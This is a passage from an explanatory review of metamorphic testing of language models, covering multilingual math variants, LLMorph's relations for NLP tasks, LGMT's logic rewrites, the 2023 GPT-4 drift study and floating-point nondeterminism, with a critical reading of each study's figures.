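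Part of the gap between languages comes from answer formatting. The prompt asked for the final answer in a particular box, and the scoring script marked an answer wrong if it could not find it. Models followed this instruction 94.5% of the time in German and 77.1% in Marathi. The gap also appeared earlier in the solutions, where models working in languages with less web text were less likely to pick out the right numbers from the question and to reach the right intermediate results.

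To test how well results can be forecast for an untested language, Enevoldsen and colleagues left out one language at a time, fitted their model to the other 14 and predicted the missing scores. The forecast for a particular language model in an unseen language was off by 5.98 percentage points on average, which is 39% better than using averages. Adding results from ten templates in the new language reduced the error to 4.19 points.

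The forecasts predict how hard a language is better than they predict how a particular model will do in it. The language features account for 92% of the differences between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how particular models do in particular languages. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model, scored 23% in English, while the forecast based on its size and the language was 75%. A developer choosing a model for Estonian could shortlist models from the forecast, but would still need to run a few dozen problems in Estonian before relying on one. Adding templates would improve precision far more than adding variants. With 100 templates, a model's score in one language has a standard error of 2.29 points, and halving that would take 400 templates.

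The project also repeated the 2024 comparison with repaired templates and newer models. Across 705 combinations of model and language, accuracy was 3.14 points lower on the variants than on the original questions. The drop was largest in Russian, at 5.5 points. In English, the language of the original claim, it was 1.7 points, with a margin of error from a 0.6-point gain to a 4.0-point drop.

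## Thirty-six relations on language tasks

A program can generate a variant of a mathematics problem and work out its answer, but no program can work out the answers for most language tasks, such as judging how positive a review is. Testers therefore check relations between answers instead. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 such tests on three models. The models' answers broke the tested relation 18% of the time. The researchers read a sample of these violations and found that nearly four in ten were false positives. The tests also missed many wrong answers because the model gave a matching wrong answer to the changed input.

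### Collecting the relations

An earlier framework, *METAL* (Hyun, Guo and Babar, 2023), used 13 relations, with changes such as swapping letters or replacing words with synonyms. It applied them to six tasks and three models: Google's PaLM, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B. The score for a change combined how often it altered the answer with how close the new text stayed to the original in meaning, so garbling a text beyond recognition would earn little credit. The researchers did not check by hand how many of the reported failures were real.

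To compile a fuller list, Cho and colleagues searched Google Scholar for work from 1998 to June 2024 on metamorphic testing and language, which gave 1,024 papers. They kept the papers that stated their relations explicitly, dropped those that tested only for bias, and followed the references to find others. They ended up with 44 papers, none from before 2018, containing 191 distinct relations for 24 tasks. *MT4NLP*, the online catalogue by Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, lists all 191 relations and is open to additions.

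Sentiment analysis has the most relations, with 32, but 20 of them come from a single paper. The 24 for translation come from 14 papers. Many entries overlap. For example, one replaces any word with a synonym, and another replaces only nouns. Most relations require the answer to stay the same when the input changes, and the next largest group requires it to change.

The researchers' tool, LLMorph, implements 36 of the 191 relations. They included the METAL relations that fitted their purpose, and favoured relations that were easy to understand and suited several tasks. Because the 36 are not a random sample, their average violation rate may not hold for the other 155.

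### One test from start to finish

In natural language inference, a model classifies how one sentence (the hypothesis) relates to another (the premise). The correct label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the two are incompatible, and "neutral" otherwise. One relation in the catalogue requires the model's label to stay the same when the text is paraphrased.

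To test this relation, LLMorph takes a premise and hypothesis from a public dataset as the source input. It prompts the language model Hermes 2 to return only a paraphrase of the text, which becomes the follow-up input. LLMorph then puts each version into the same task prompt, sends both to the model under test and compares the answers. In the researchers' example, GPT-4 answered "neutral" to the original and "entailment" to the paraphrase, so LLMorph reported a violation.

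The correct answer was "neutral", because the premise gives no evidence that the man it describes is performing. He could be playing at home.

Hermes 2 makes 21 of the 36 changes, and ordinary code makes the other 15. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) gives an example of a change made by code, which adds random spaces. GPT-4o received a sentence stating that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and had to say which geological features glaciers form. It correctly answered "unknown" at first, but answered "cirque" when the spaces were added.

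### Violation rates by task and relation

For the main study, the researchers drew 1,000 examples from a public dataset for each of four tasks. When a task's input had two parts, such as a premise and a hypothesis, LLMorph changed the first part, the second part and both, where possible, and counted each as a separate test. A test group is a source input together with its follow-up. The paper reports 561,267 groups in total, but its tables add up to 549,548.

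| Task | What the model must do | How LLMorph compares answers | Violation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | answer a question from a given passage | similarity of the two texts | 12 |
| Natural language inference | choose one of three labels | exact match | 17 |
| Sentiment analysis | give a number for how positive a text is | difference between the numbers, with a tolerance of 0.1 | 25 |
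| Relation extraction | state how two people or things in a passage are related | similarity of the two texts | 32 |

GPT-4 broke the relations least often, in 14% of groups, followed by Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with 18% and Hermes 2 with 21%. The rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%, with a median of 15%. These are some of them:

| Change to the input | Required answer | Violation rate (%) |
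|---|---|---|
| Swap two things whose relation has a direction | opposite | 80 |
| Remove keywords | different | 39 |
| Add a negation | different | 27 |
| Replace characters with random ones | same | 23 |
| Insert words | same | 17 |
| Paraphrase | same | 17 |
| Add a random sentence at the end | same | 11 |
| Change capital letters | same | 10 |
| No change | same | 10 |

The "no change" relation sends the model the same input twice. Other researchers had proposed it for fake news detectors, but here it also serves as a control for the model's own randomness. Its violation rate was 10%, compared with 17% for inserting words, which LLMorph tested on about the same mix of tasks. More than half of the violations in the word-insertion tests might therefore have occurred without the inserted words. The comparison is rougher for relations such as paraphrasing. LLMorph applied these separately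 to each part of the input, and so tested them more on question answering and inference, where violations were rarer. Even so, 10% is a large part of the average violation rate of 18%.

Two relations derived from formal logic had violation rates that rounded to 0%. They forbid only the label "contradiction" in certain cases, so a model can satisfy them with either of the other two.

The relation with the 80% rate applies only to relation extraction. If a passage describes one person as the parent of another, swapping the two names in the question should change the answer from "parent" to "child". But many pairs are related in more than one way. Cho and colleagues cite Charles I and Charles II, for whom both "son" and "successor" are acceptable. A model could answer "father" in one direction and "successor" in the other. A script could report a violation because these answers are not opposites,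 even though both are true. The researchers suggest that such cases explain much of the high rate.

They also list this relation among the most effective ones, with many violations and few false positives. These two judgements are hard to reconcile, and the second rests on only nine violations that the researchers read. The violation rate is also uncertain, because the violations add up to 95% instead of 80% when the paper divides the same groups by whether the source answer was correct.

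### What labelled data catches

All four datasets come with labels, which are answers recorded as correct. Cho and colleagues used them to check each source answer and to compare metamorphic testing with ordinary labelled testing. Averaged over their results, the groups divide as follows:

- In about 53%, the source answer was correct and the relation held.
- In 27%, the source answer was wrong but the relation held, so the metamorphic test missed the error.
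- In 11%, the relation failed although the source answer was correct.
- In 10%, the source answer was wrong and the relation failed.

The source answer was wrong in 37% of cases. The relation failed in only 10% and held in the other 27% because the model's errors were consistent, so the test missed nearly three quarters of the wrong answers. Zheng and colleagues describe the same problem in tools that look for invented facts by rewording a question, since a model may repeat the same falsehood in every version. One such tool, DrHall, varies the way the model reaches its answer, for example by asking in several languages. This can expose more errors, but it still misses any that the model repeats in every variation.

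The results by task, in percent, show something the averages hide.

| Task | Source right, relation holds | Source wrong, relation holds | Source right, relation fails | Source wrong, relation fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 67 | 21 | 9 | 3 |
| Natural language inference | 59 | 23 | 13 | 6 |
| Sentiment analysis | 59 | 13 | 22 | 5 |
| Relation extraction | 9 | 57 | 4 | 30 |

In question answering, the relation failed in about 12% of the groups with a correct source answer (9 of 76 points) and about 13% of those with a wrong one (3 of 24). The figures are 18% and 21% for inference, 27% and 28% for sentiment, and 31% and 34% for relation extraction. A violation therefore barely helps predict whether the original answer was wrong. It may still show that the model is unreliable, but a team that used violations to find wrong answers to users' original questions would do little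 better than picking answers at random.

The labels are unreliable in relation extraction, where 87% of the source answers don't match them. The dataset often lists several correct relations for a pair, and the researchers picked one at random as the label, so a model that named another correct relation would be marked wrong. This inflates the average share of wrong answers that the metamorphic tests missed, although the share is still 13% to 23% in the other three tasks.

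Cho and colleagues present the 11% as faults that labelled testing misses and metamorphic testing finds without human labour. If the violation is real and the label is right, the follow-up answer must be the wrong one. But for a same-answer relation, the source input's label also applies to the follow-up, so a team with labels could find these errors directly. Some of the 11% are false positives.

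### Reading the violations by hand

To find out how many violations were real faults, the researchers randomly picked three for each combination of model, task and relation, 967 in total, and judged 62% of them to be real. (The paper's introduction gives the total as 937, but 967 is closer to the 972 expected from three for each of the 324 combinations.)

This is not an estimate for all roughly 99,000 violations, because a combination with very few violations counted as much as one with thousands. The three researchers also divided the sample among themselves, so there is no measure of how often two of them would have agreed.

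The false positive rate ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and task. Part of this range may be due to chance, because the researchers read only nine violations for each relation tested on a single task. If 38% of such violations were false positives, a random sample of nine would often contain anywhere from one to six.

Faulty changes to the input were the most common cause. Some altered the input too much, as when the misspelling tool turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile. Others altered it too little for a relation that required a different answer. The same kind of change can also be valid for one task but not for another. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" doesn't change the meaning of a question about buildings, but replacing "great" with "superb" may make a film review more positive. The irrelevant clauses in mathematics problems raised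 the same doubt about whether the correct answer had changed.

The other main cause of false positives was how the script compared answers. In question answering, 31% of the false positives came from pairs in which both answers meant "unknown" but the script did not treat them as equivalent. In relation extraction, 24% came from pairs like "son" and "successor". Inference had no false positives of this type, because the model could give only three answers and the script compared them exactly.

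Earlier studies of metamorphic testing on language software, mostly translation programs, reported false positive rates from 0% to 57%. Cho and colleagues conclude that language models do not make false positives substantially more of a problem. They attribute the problem to the ambiguity of language. For example, the instruction "replace keywords with unrelated terms" does not specify which words are keywords or which terms are unrelated.

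### Where to set the similarity threshold

To compare free-text answers, LLMorph uses a small language model that turns each text into a list of numbers. If u and v are the lists for the two answers, their similarity is

s = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. The researchers started with a threshold of 0.6, borrowed from METAL, and examined some pairs of outputs by hand. They then chose two thresholds that kept 75% of the true positives. Answers count as equivalent if s is at least 0.8, and as different if it is at most 0.4.

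A pair of answers with a similarity of 0.6 therefore violates either kind of relation, because it is too dissimilar for a same-answer relation and too similar for a changed-answer one. The researchers introduced separate thresholds to reduce false positives, but taken literally, these rules produce more violations than a single threshold of 0.6 would. The 12% rate for question answering and the 32% rate for relation extraction depend on the choice of thresholds as well as on the models.

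Terragni recommends running the same tests whenever a team changes its model or prompt and watching for a change in the violation rate. The threshold also complicates this use. A steady share of false positives would not distort the comparison, but if a new model writes "The passage does not mention this" where the old one wrote "unknown", the rate could rise even if the new model makes no more mistakes.

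### Filtering out false positives

Cho and colleagues ran all the groups with violations nine more times to check whether randomness had caused the failures. Only 28% failed in all ten runs, while 62% failed in at least six. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern, but the 10% violation rate for unchanged inputs suggests that it matters more than they think. They also did not repeat the groups that had passed, some of which would probably have failed on another run.

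Keeping only the violations that recur in all ten runs would discard most of the real faults, since only 21% of them recurred every time. It would keep 46% of the violations caused by a faulty change to the input, such as a bad paraphrase, because rerunning the model doesn't correct the input. The filter works better against errors in comparing answers, of which at most 11% recurred every time, because the model's wording often changes between runs.

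In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) checked the changed texts before counting failures. They tested small models with at most about 500 million parameters, each trained for a single classification task. One of their changes deletes the word that most influenced the model's answer. If that word is "superb" in a film review, the review may no longer be positive without it.

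One of the models, DistilBERT, appeared to fail on 17.57% of the film reviews changed in this way. Chen and Besenk then applied two filters. The first used another model to check that the original and changed texts implied each other, and the second rejected changed texts that read much less naturally than the original. The failure rate fell to 1.71%. When a language model reworded the influential word instead of deleting it, the rate fell less, from 7.10% to 2.54%.

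Human annotators checked 383 pairs of texts. They judged that 94.7% of the changed texts accepted by the first filter had kept their correct label. But the published counts imply that about three in five of the texts it rejected had also kept theirs. The filter therefore rejects many fair tests, so 1.71% may be too low, while 17.57% is too high.

### Relations, tasks and models

Cho and colleagues conclude that a relation's effectiveness depends on the relation itself and the task, and varies little between models. Violation rates fit this conclusion, as they differed by up to 80 points between relations, 20 between tasks and only 7 between models. The share of real faults was also similar for all three models. But 36 relations will usually have a wider range than three models, even if relations and models matter equally. The three models were also fairly similar, since all were general-purpose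 chat models from 2023 and 2024. One of them, Hermes 2, also wrote many of the changed inputs it was tested on.

Chen and Besenk's results suggest that failure rates can depend heavily on the model. On a task that sorts news stories into four topics, they used a language model to weaken or remove the most influential word. After filtering, the failure rate was 0.43% for BART-large, 14.42% for a version of Qwen2.5 0.5B that writes the topic as text, and 1.96% for another version of Qwen2.5 0.5B that chooses from a fixed list of topics. On a task that classifies software issues, the same change gave rates between 5.89% and 8.48% for all four models. A team can therefore reuse LLMorph's relations on a new model, but the ones that worked best on GPT-4 may not work best there.

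The claim that some relations find more faults than others has better support. Zheng and colleagues describe a later study that searched for the best combinations of METAL's relations. In that study, a few changes, including replacing characters with lookalikes and words with synonyms that fit the context, exposed failures across many tasks.

Cho and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. Zheng and colleagues cite a preliminary evaluation of two somewhat newer models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. It used a tool called PromptOps to make nine kinds of small change to yes-or-no questions, such as adding typing errors. The models still switched between "yes" and "no", at rates from small to more than 30% depending on the setting. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so these figures and the 18% average are not good estimates for current models.

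## Logic problems rewritten into equivalent ones

Nearly four in ten of the violations that Cho and colleagues read by hand were false positives, often because a rewording had changed the meaning. Formal logic seems to avoid this problem, since its laws turn one statement into another that is true in exactly the same situations. In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) used these laws to build pairs of logic problems with the same answer, and gave them to six language models. The models contradicted themselves on 21% to 29% of the pairs. However, the laws guarantee equivalence only between formulas, and the English versions that the models read may differ in meaning. In the failure that the paper presents as representative, the model gave different answers to the two problems, and both were right.

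### From English to formulas and back

An LGMT problem consists of some premises and a conclusion, and the model must choose one of three answers. "True" means that the conclusion follows from the premises, "False" that its opposite follows, and "Unknown" that neither does. Here are three small problems that share the premise "if it rains, the road is wet":

| Second premise | Conclusion | Answer |
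|---|---|---|
| It is raining | The road is wet | True |
| It is raining | The road is not wet | False |
| The road is wet | It is raining | Unknown |

The last answer is "Unknown" because somebody may have washed the road.

The law of contraposition swaps the two halves of an if-statement and negates both. With R for "it rains" and W for "the road is wet",

R → W ≡ ¬W → ¬R

where → means "if … then", ¬ means "not" and ≡ means "is equivalent to". The rule becomes "if the road is not wet, it does not rain". Both versions exclude rain on a dry road and allow everything else, so all three answers in the table stay the same. A model that answers "True" with one version and "Unknown" with the other has broken the relation.

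LGMT starts from problems in which every sentence already has a formula in first-order logic, a notation that can express "all" and "some". A program rewrites a formula, and a language model translates the result into English, with instructions not to simplify it. Sentences whose formulas did not change keep their original wording. *LGMT*, a later paper on the software (Zhou, Fang and Zheng, 2026), explains how users can add their own rewrites. The software tries each new rewrite on five sample problems and uses Z3, a program that reasons about formulas, to check that the results are equivalent to the originals. A faulty rewrite could pass these five checks and still fail on other problems.

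Contraposition is only an illustration in the main paper. The 20 relations that LGMT uses fall into four groups:

| Group | Relations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent formulas | 10 | "if A, then B" becomes "not A, or B" |
| Renamed symbols | 2 | "social media application" becomes "property P" throughout |
| Rearranged premises | 5 | two premises change places, or one appears twice |
| Rewritten conclusions | 3 | the conclusion gains "or five times five equals one" |

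### Violations by model and group

Zhou and colleagues took 6,240 problems from three public collections, FOLIO, LogicNLI and ProverQA. The relations produced 76,298 pairs from these, and the team sampled up to 200 pairs per relation, 3,091 in all. One relation fitted none of the problems. FOLIO supplied 2,673 of the sampled pairs, so the results depend mostly on that collection. The prompt asked each model to reason step by step. These are the violation rates, in percent:

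| Model | All pairs | Formulas | Symbols | Premises | Conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 20.8 | 21.4 | 31.8 | 10.6 | 29.7 |
| o4-mini | 22.1 | 24.7 | 27.8 | 14.4 | 26.3 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 24.7 | 24.9 | 35.0 | 15.9 | 32.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.4 | 25.0 | 35.3 | 16.1 | 35.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.8 | 25.0 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 39.2 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 29.4 | 27.9 | 36.5 | 21.9 | 40.2 |

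Every model did best when only the order of the premises changed. Models contradicted themselves most often when the rewrite added a false alternative to the conclusion, such as the one about five times five. The average contradiction rate for this relation was 37.5%, and DeepSeek Reasoner's was 53%.

The paper compares LGMT with ordinary scoring against recorded answers, but not with other metamorphic tools. GPT-5.2 got 73.3% of the original problems right, but got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs. It violated the relation on 22% of the problems it had answered correctly and 38% of those it had answered wrongly. A violation is therefore some evidence that the original answer was wrong, whereas it was almost none in the language tasks of Cho and colleagues. The test still missed 62% of GPT-5.2's wrong answers, because the model gave the same wrong answer to both versions.

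A model's violation rate can also rise while the model improves. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek Reasoner's violation rate rose from 20.7% to 29.4%, but the share of pairs with two right answers also rose, from 49.9% to 56.7%. Violations increased because the model gave the same wrong answer to both problems in a pair less often. Adding worked examples lowered its violation rate to 20.5% and raised the share of pairs with two right answers to 69.8%. The examples also helped GPT-5.2, but DeepSeek Chat's violation rate rose slightly.

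### What the proof leaves out

Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample of 360 of the 4,613 violations for false positives. GPT-5.4 compared each rewritten problem with its formulas and flagged 54 as doubtful, and people then reviewed those 54. The audit found four bad translations and one misread answer, a false positive rate of 1.4% (5 of 360).

That figure is probably much too low. Nobody read the other 306 cases, and the audit compared the new English with the formula, not with the original English that the model under test was first given. If the formula misstates the original sentence, the two English versions have different meanings and the audit will not detect the difference.

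In the representative failure, the original problem is about a text summarisation model that "is trained with machine learning algorithms". Such algorithms are supervised, unsupervised or reinforcement learning, and the premises rule out the last two. The tested model correctly concluded that supervised learning is used. LGMT then replaced the meaningful words with codes such as "Pre1", and the model changed its answer to "Unknown".

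In the formulas, the premise about training is "for all x, if the summarisation model is trained with x, then x is a machine learning algorithm". That would be true even if nobody had trained the model with anything. The other premises also begin with "for all", so none of the premises establishes that a training algorithm exists, which the conclusion requires. "Unknown" is therefore the right answer, and the tested model gave this reason for it. Zhou and colleagues interpret the change as a sign that the model depends on familiar words.

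How often this happens depends on how good the formulas are. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, checked FOLIO's validation set by hand and found incorrect formulas in 117 of 275 entries (42.5%). An entry is either a single conclusion or a set of about six premises, so the error rate per sentence is lower, nearer 18%. They also corrected the recorded answers for 17 of the 202 conclusions. LGMT used 995 FOLIO problems, most of which must have come from outside this set, but *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports faulty formulas in FOLIO's training set too. *LINC* (2023) had already listed eight validation problems whose recorded answers contradicted their own formulas.

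Zhou and colleagues removed formulas that a program could not read, but this check does not catch readable formulas with the wrong meaning. Such an error affects a pair only if LGMT translates that sentence again and the difference changes the answer. The published figures don't show how many violations these errors caused.

The translation may also cause violations when the formula is right. One relation renames a variable inside a formula, from x to y. "Every bird can fly" is the same English sentence whether the formula calls the bird x or y, so the change should hardly affect a reader, but it produced violations in 35.6% of pairs, though on only 22 problems. Reordering premises, repeating one or adding an irrelevant one leaves the original sentences intact, and these relations had violation rates of only 15% to 16%. Some apparent failures of logic may therefore be failures to understand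 sentences such as "x bears relation Pre3 to labeledData". One exception to this pattern is putting a formula's quantifiers ("for all x, for all y") in a standard order, which had a rate of only 15.6%.

A simple control would be to translate every formula back into English without rewriting it first. Zhou and colleagues report no such control and no repeated runs of unchanged problems. Instead, they used each model's least random setting where the provider allowed it.

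Testers can also rename things without using formulas. *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* uses questions about triangles and squares, and one version calls the shapes "marmals" and "wusps" and explains how many sides each has. The paper reports that accuracy tended to fall with the new names, but generally not by a significant amount. Most of the 24 models already scored close to 50% on these yes-or-no questions, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

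Even a correct formula with a faithful translation can mislead, because English words carry implications that logical symbols lack. LGMT's rewrite of "if A, then B" would turn the rain rule into "either it does not rain, or the road is wet". In logic, "or" allows both parts to be true, but many readers take "either … or" to mean exactly one of the two. On that reading, a wet road proves that it is raining, so the third answer in the table changes from "Unknown" to "True". LGMT's own worked example uses this form to say that each person either is not a citizen of Lawton Park or uses a certain zip code. Someone called Daniel uses the code, so a reader could wrongly infer that he lives there, although the example's question is about somebody else. Brunello and colleagues treat "either … or" as ambiguous and choose the exclusive reading by default.

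### The same answer can be harder to reach

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested contraposition with 350 base questions and four rewrites of each, all checked by hand. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly. It got both the base question and its contrapositive right in 72.4% of cases, compared with 98.7% when the rewrite only put the question in the passive voice. o4-mini got both the base question and its contrapositive right in 98.6% of cases.

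Some difference is to be expected. Given "if it rains, the road is wet" and "it is raining", a solver reaches the answer in one step. Given the contrapositive instead, the solver has to suppose that the road is dry, infer that it is not raining, and notice the contradiction. GPT-5.4-mini's figure was 72.4% without reasoning and 94.5% at high reasoning effort. The contrapositive category is also loose. One item asks whether it would be incorrect to claim that cats are not mammals, which is closer to a double negation.

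More reasoning did not always help. On questions about "all" and "some", the full GPT-5.4 answered all five versions correctly in 92% of cases without reasoning, but in only 20% with high effort. It replied "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions. Gu and Chen marked all these replies wrong and describe the model as overcautious. But in first-order logic, "all the students passed" is true when there were no students, so "some student passed" does not follow from it. If the questions depend on such inferences, some of those replies were defensible, like the "Unknown" about the summarisation model.

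In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that rewording a problem changes models' answers more often than chance alone would. They generated the original and rewritten problems from formulas and put both into English with the same procedure, so the two versions differ less in style than LGMT's do. They also ran the unchanged problems again to measure randomness. Three models, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B, changed their answers on 21.1% to 37.5% of the problems after a mixture of rewrites, about 20 percentage points more than on a repeat of the original.

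Accuracy also fell by up to 20 points, so the rewritten problems may just have been harder. Liu and colleagues argue that difficulty is not the main cause. They compared the mixed rewrites with rewrites that used a single law and found that o3's answers went from right to wrong in 12.5% of cases and from wrong to right in 10.8%. If one version were much harder, most of the changes should have been in the same direction.

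But that comparison was between two rewritten versions. A 20-point fall in accuracy from the originals to the rewrites means that, for every 100 problems, changes from right to wrong outnumbered changes from wrong to right by 20. Extra difficulty would produce that pattern. But difficulty can't fully explain the results, because Qwen3-Next gave different answers to two rewritten versions of a problem 18% to 19% of the time, and to repeats of the same version only 2.6% of the time.

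Liu and colleagues conclude that models struggle to recognise logical equivalence, but their experiment doesn't test this directly, because the models were given each version of a problem separately and weren't asked to compare them. Explaining the rewriting laws in the prompt made little difference. Gemini's accuracy on the mixed rewrites rose from 67.7% to 70.4%, while Qwen's fell from 66.9% to 66.1%.

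### Nineteen problems in eight versions

de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, moved from pure logic to 19 problems in physics, economics, biology and other subjects. They tested seven open-weight models as "reasoning agents", although each model simply received a problem and a request to solve it step by step. Every problem came in eight versions: unchanged, paraphrased, with its facts reordered, longer, shorter, set in an academic context, set in a business context, and with a contrasting scenario added. The researchers acknowledge that the last of these does not strictly preserve the meaning.

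Qwen3-30B, with 30 billion parameters, was the most stable at 79.6%, ahead of its 235-billion-parameter sibling at 69.7%. The paper concludes that larger models are more fragile. Its own figures for the other two families with two sizes show the opposite on this measure:

| Family | Smaller model (% stable) | Larger model (% stable) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 79.6 (30B) | 69.7 (235B) |
| Hermes 4 | 50.7 (70B) | 67.1 (405B) |
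| gpt-oss | 27.0 (20B) | 64.5 (120B) |

The researchers measured how similar each reply was to a reference solution, much as LLMorph compares free-text answers, and counted a result as stable if a rewrite changed this similarity by less than 0.05. A result could therefore count as stable even if the answer changed, because two replies that differ only in the final number could be almost equally similar to the solution. A correct reply in a different style could also count as unstable. In addition, a limit of 1,024 tokens may have cut off replies from models that write long solutions.

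Each percentage is out of 152 results (19 problems in eight versions each), so Qwen3-30B was stable in 121 cases and the larger model in 106. The margin of error on 79.6% would be about 6 points if all 152 results were independent, and about 18 points if the eight results for each problem always agreed, since there would then be in effect only 19 results. The actual margin is between the two. The paper does not list the 10-point gap between the two Qwen models among its statistically significant differences. With one run per version at a fairly random setting, the study can show that gpt-oss-20b's replies varied far more than Qwen3-30B's, but it can't establish how size affects stability.

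### Auditing the rewrite and the error separately

*Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (Li, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for counting failures. When a model's answer differs from the recorded one, a reviewer checks, in order, that the new prompt still poses the original task, that the script extracted the answer the model gave, and that this answer is wrong. Only a case that passes all three checks counts as a model error. The first check would have caught the summarisation example, because the reviewer compares the new prompt with the original problem, not with an intermediate formula.

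Li applied the rule to small banks of 12 and 18 reasoning tasks. The prompts varied in the answer format requested, whether they included a distracting number or a tempting shortcut, and the order in which the model was instructed to read the question. Each of these had three options, which makes 27 prompts per task. The models were small, with about 4 to 7 billion parameters. Of 65 mismatches in the audited runs, 61 were real errors and four came from answer formats or extraction. No rewrite had changed the task, probably because the task's wording stayed the same.

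Li also counts distinct prompts, because repeated failures on the same prompt are not separate discoveries. In the last experiment, 24 confirmed errors came from 12 distinct prompts.

The protocol also allowed a fair comparison of guided and random search. Random search chose prompt options with equal probability, while guided search favoured options that had already appeared in prompts that the models answered wrongly. Both used the same tasks, models and number of attempts.

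| Experiment | Total responses | Confirmed errors, guided | Confirmed errors, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tasks, three models | 270 | 15 | 17 |
| 18 tasks, Qwen2.5-7B | 90 | 2 | 3 |
| 18 tasks, Qwen2.5-7B, no initial preferences | 192 | 13 | 11 |

The guided search did no better than the other method, and the two mostly found the same prompts. If Li had reported only the guided search's 30 errors, the guided search would have looked successful.

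This search had little chance to learn, however. In the last experiment, every option started with a score of zero, and each wrong answer added 0.05 to the scores of the options used. By the method's formula, one wrong answer could increase an option's probability from 33% to at most 38%, and each run had only 24 attempts. The method also never learned which tasks were difficult, because it chose them at random. Guided search can work, as Mondorf and colleagues found with mathematics problems.

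## Two versions of one model

Most of the tests so far changed the input to a single model, but a tester can also run the same input on two versions of a model, as McKeeman suggested for a company replacing an old compiler. Users do this informally whenever a new version gives a different answer from the one they relied on. But a language model's answer can also change without any update, so a tester has to know how often that happens before attributing a difference to the update.

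### Prime numbers in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 by asking each whether 500 numbers, such as 17077, were prime. The March version got 97.6% right and the June version 2.4%. The older GPT-3.5 improved from 7.4% to 86.8% between its March and June versions. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse, and the paper seemed to confirm it.

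All 500 numbers were prime, so the correct answer was always "yes". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and added 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30, so that the last digit would not reveal the answer. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction. None of the four versions could do the task. The updates had changed the models' default answers, which looked like a large decline in GPT-4 and a large improvement in GPT-3.5 because the original test contained only primes.

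Chen and colleagues then revised their paper and added 500 composite numbers, drawn at random between 1,000 and 20,000. On the mixed set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version called about 99% of the numbers composite, which would score about 50% without any knowledge of primes. But the March version's accuracy was much higher than Narayanan and Kapoor's result would suggest.

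The choice of composite numbers probably explains the difference. About two thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5, and the March version could recognize these. Given 16450, it stopped after identifying the number as even. If it still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right, which is close to two thirds. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed these easy cases.

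Because the June version had stopped writing out its steps, it also failed on the easy cases, except where its default answer happened to be right. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4, although the prompt asked it to think step by step. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which come from its expensive initial training, from its behaviour, which cheaper later training can change at any time. They found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost a capability, but no one showed that a different prompt would have restored the steps. For a developer whose product relied on the March behaviour, the practical effect was much the same as if the capability had been lost.

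GPT-4's apparent decline at programming had a similar cause. Chen and colleagues had counted a program as working only if the whole reply ran without changes, and the June version had started adding formatting marks around its code. When they removed the marks for the revised paper, about 70% of the June version's programs worked, compared with about 50% of the March version's.

### The same model twice

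A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model samples its next token. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), but the same prompt can still produce different replies.

The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. In Python, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model performs billions of additions for each token, and graphics processors (GPUs) group these additions differently depending on the hardware and the batch size (the number of requests handled together).

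In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's accuracy varies with hardware and batch size. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They also compared number formats. BF16, a common 16-bit format, rounds 1.00012 to 1, while the 32-bit format FP32 keeps the difference. The table gives the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the 12 setups, in percentage points.

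| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so the standard deviation of 9.15 points amounts to less than three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's score varied by about 1 point.

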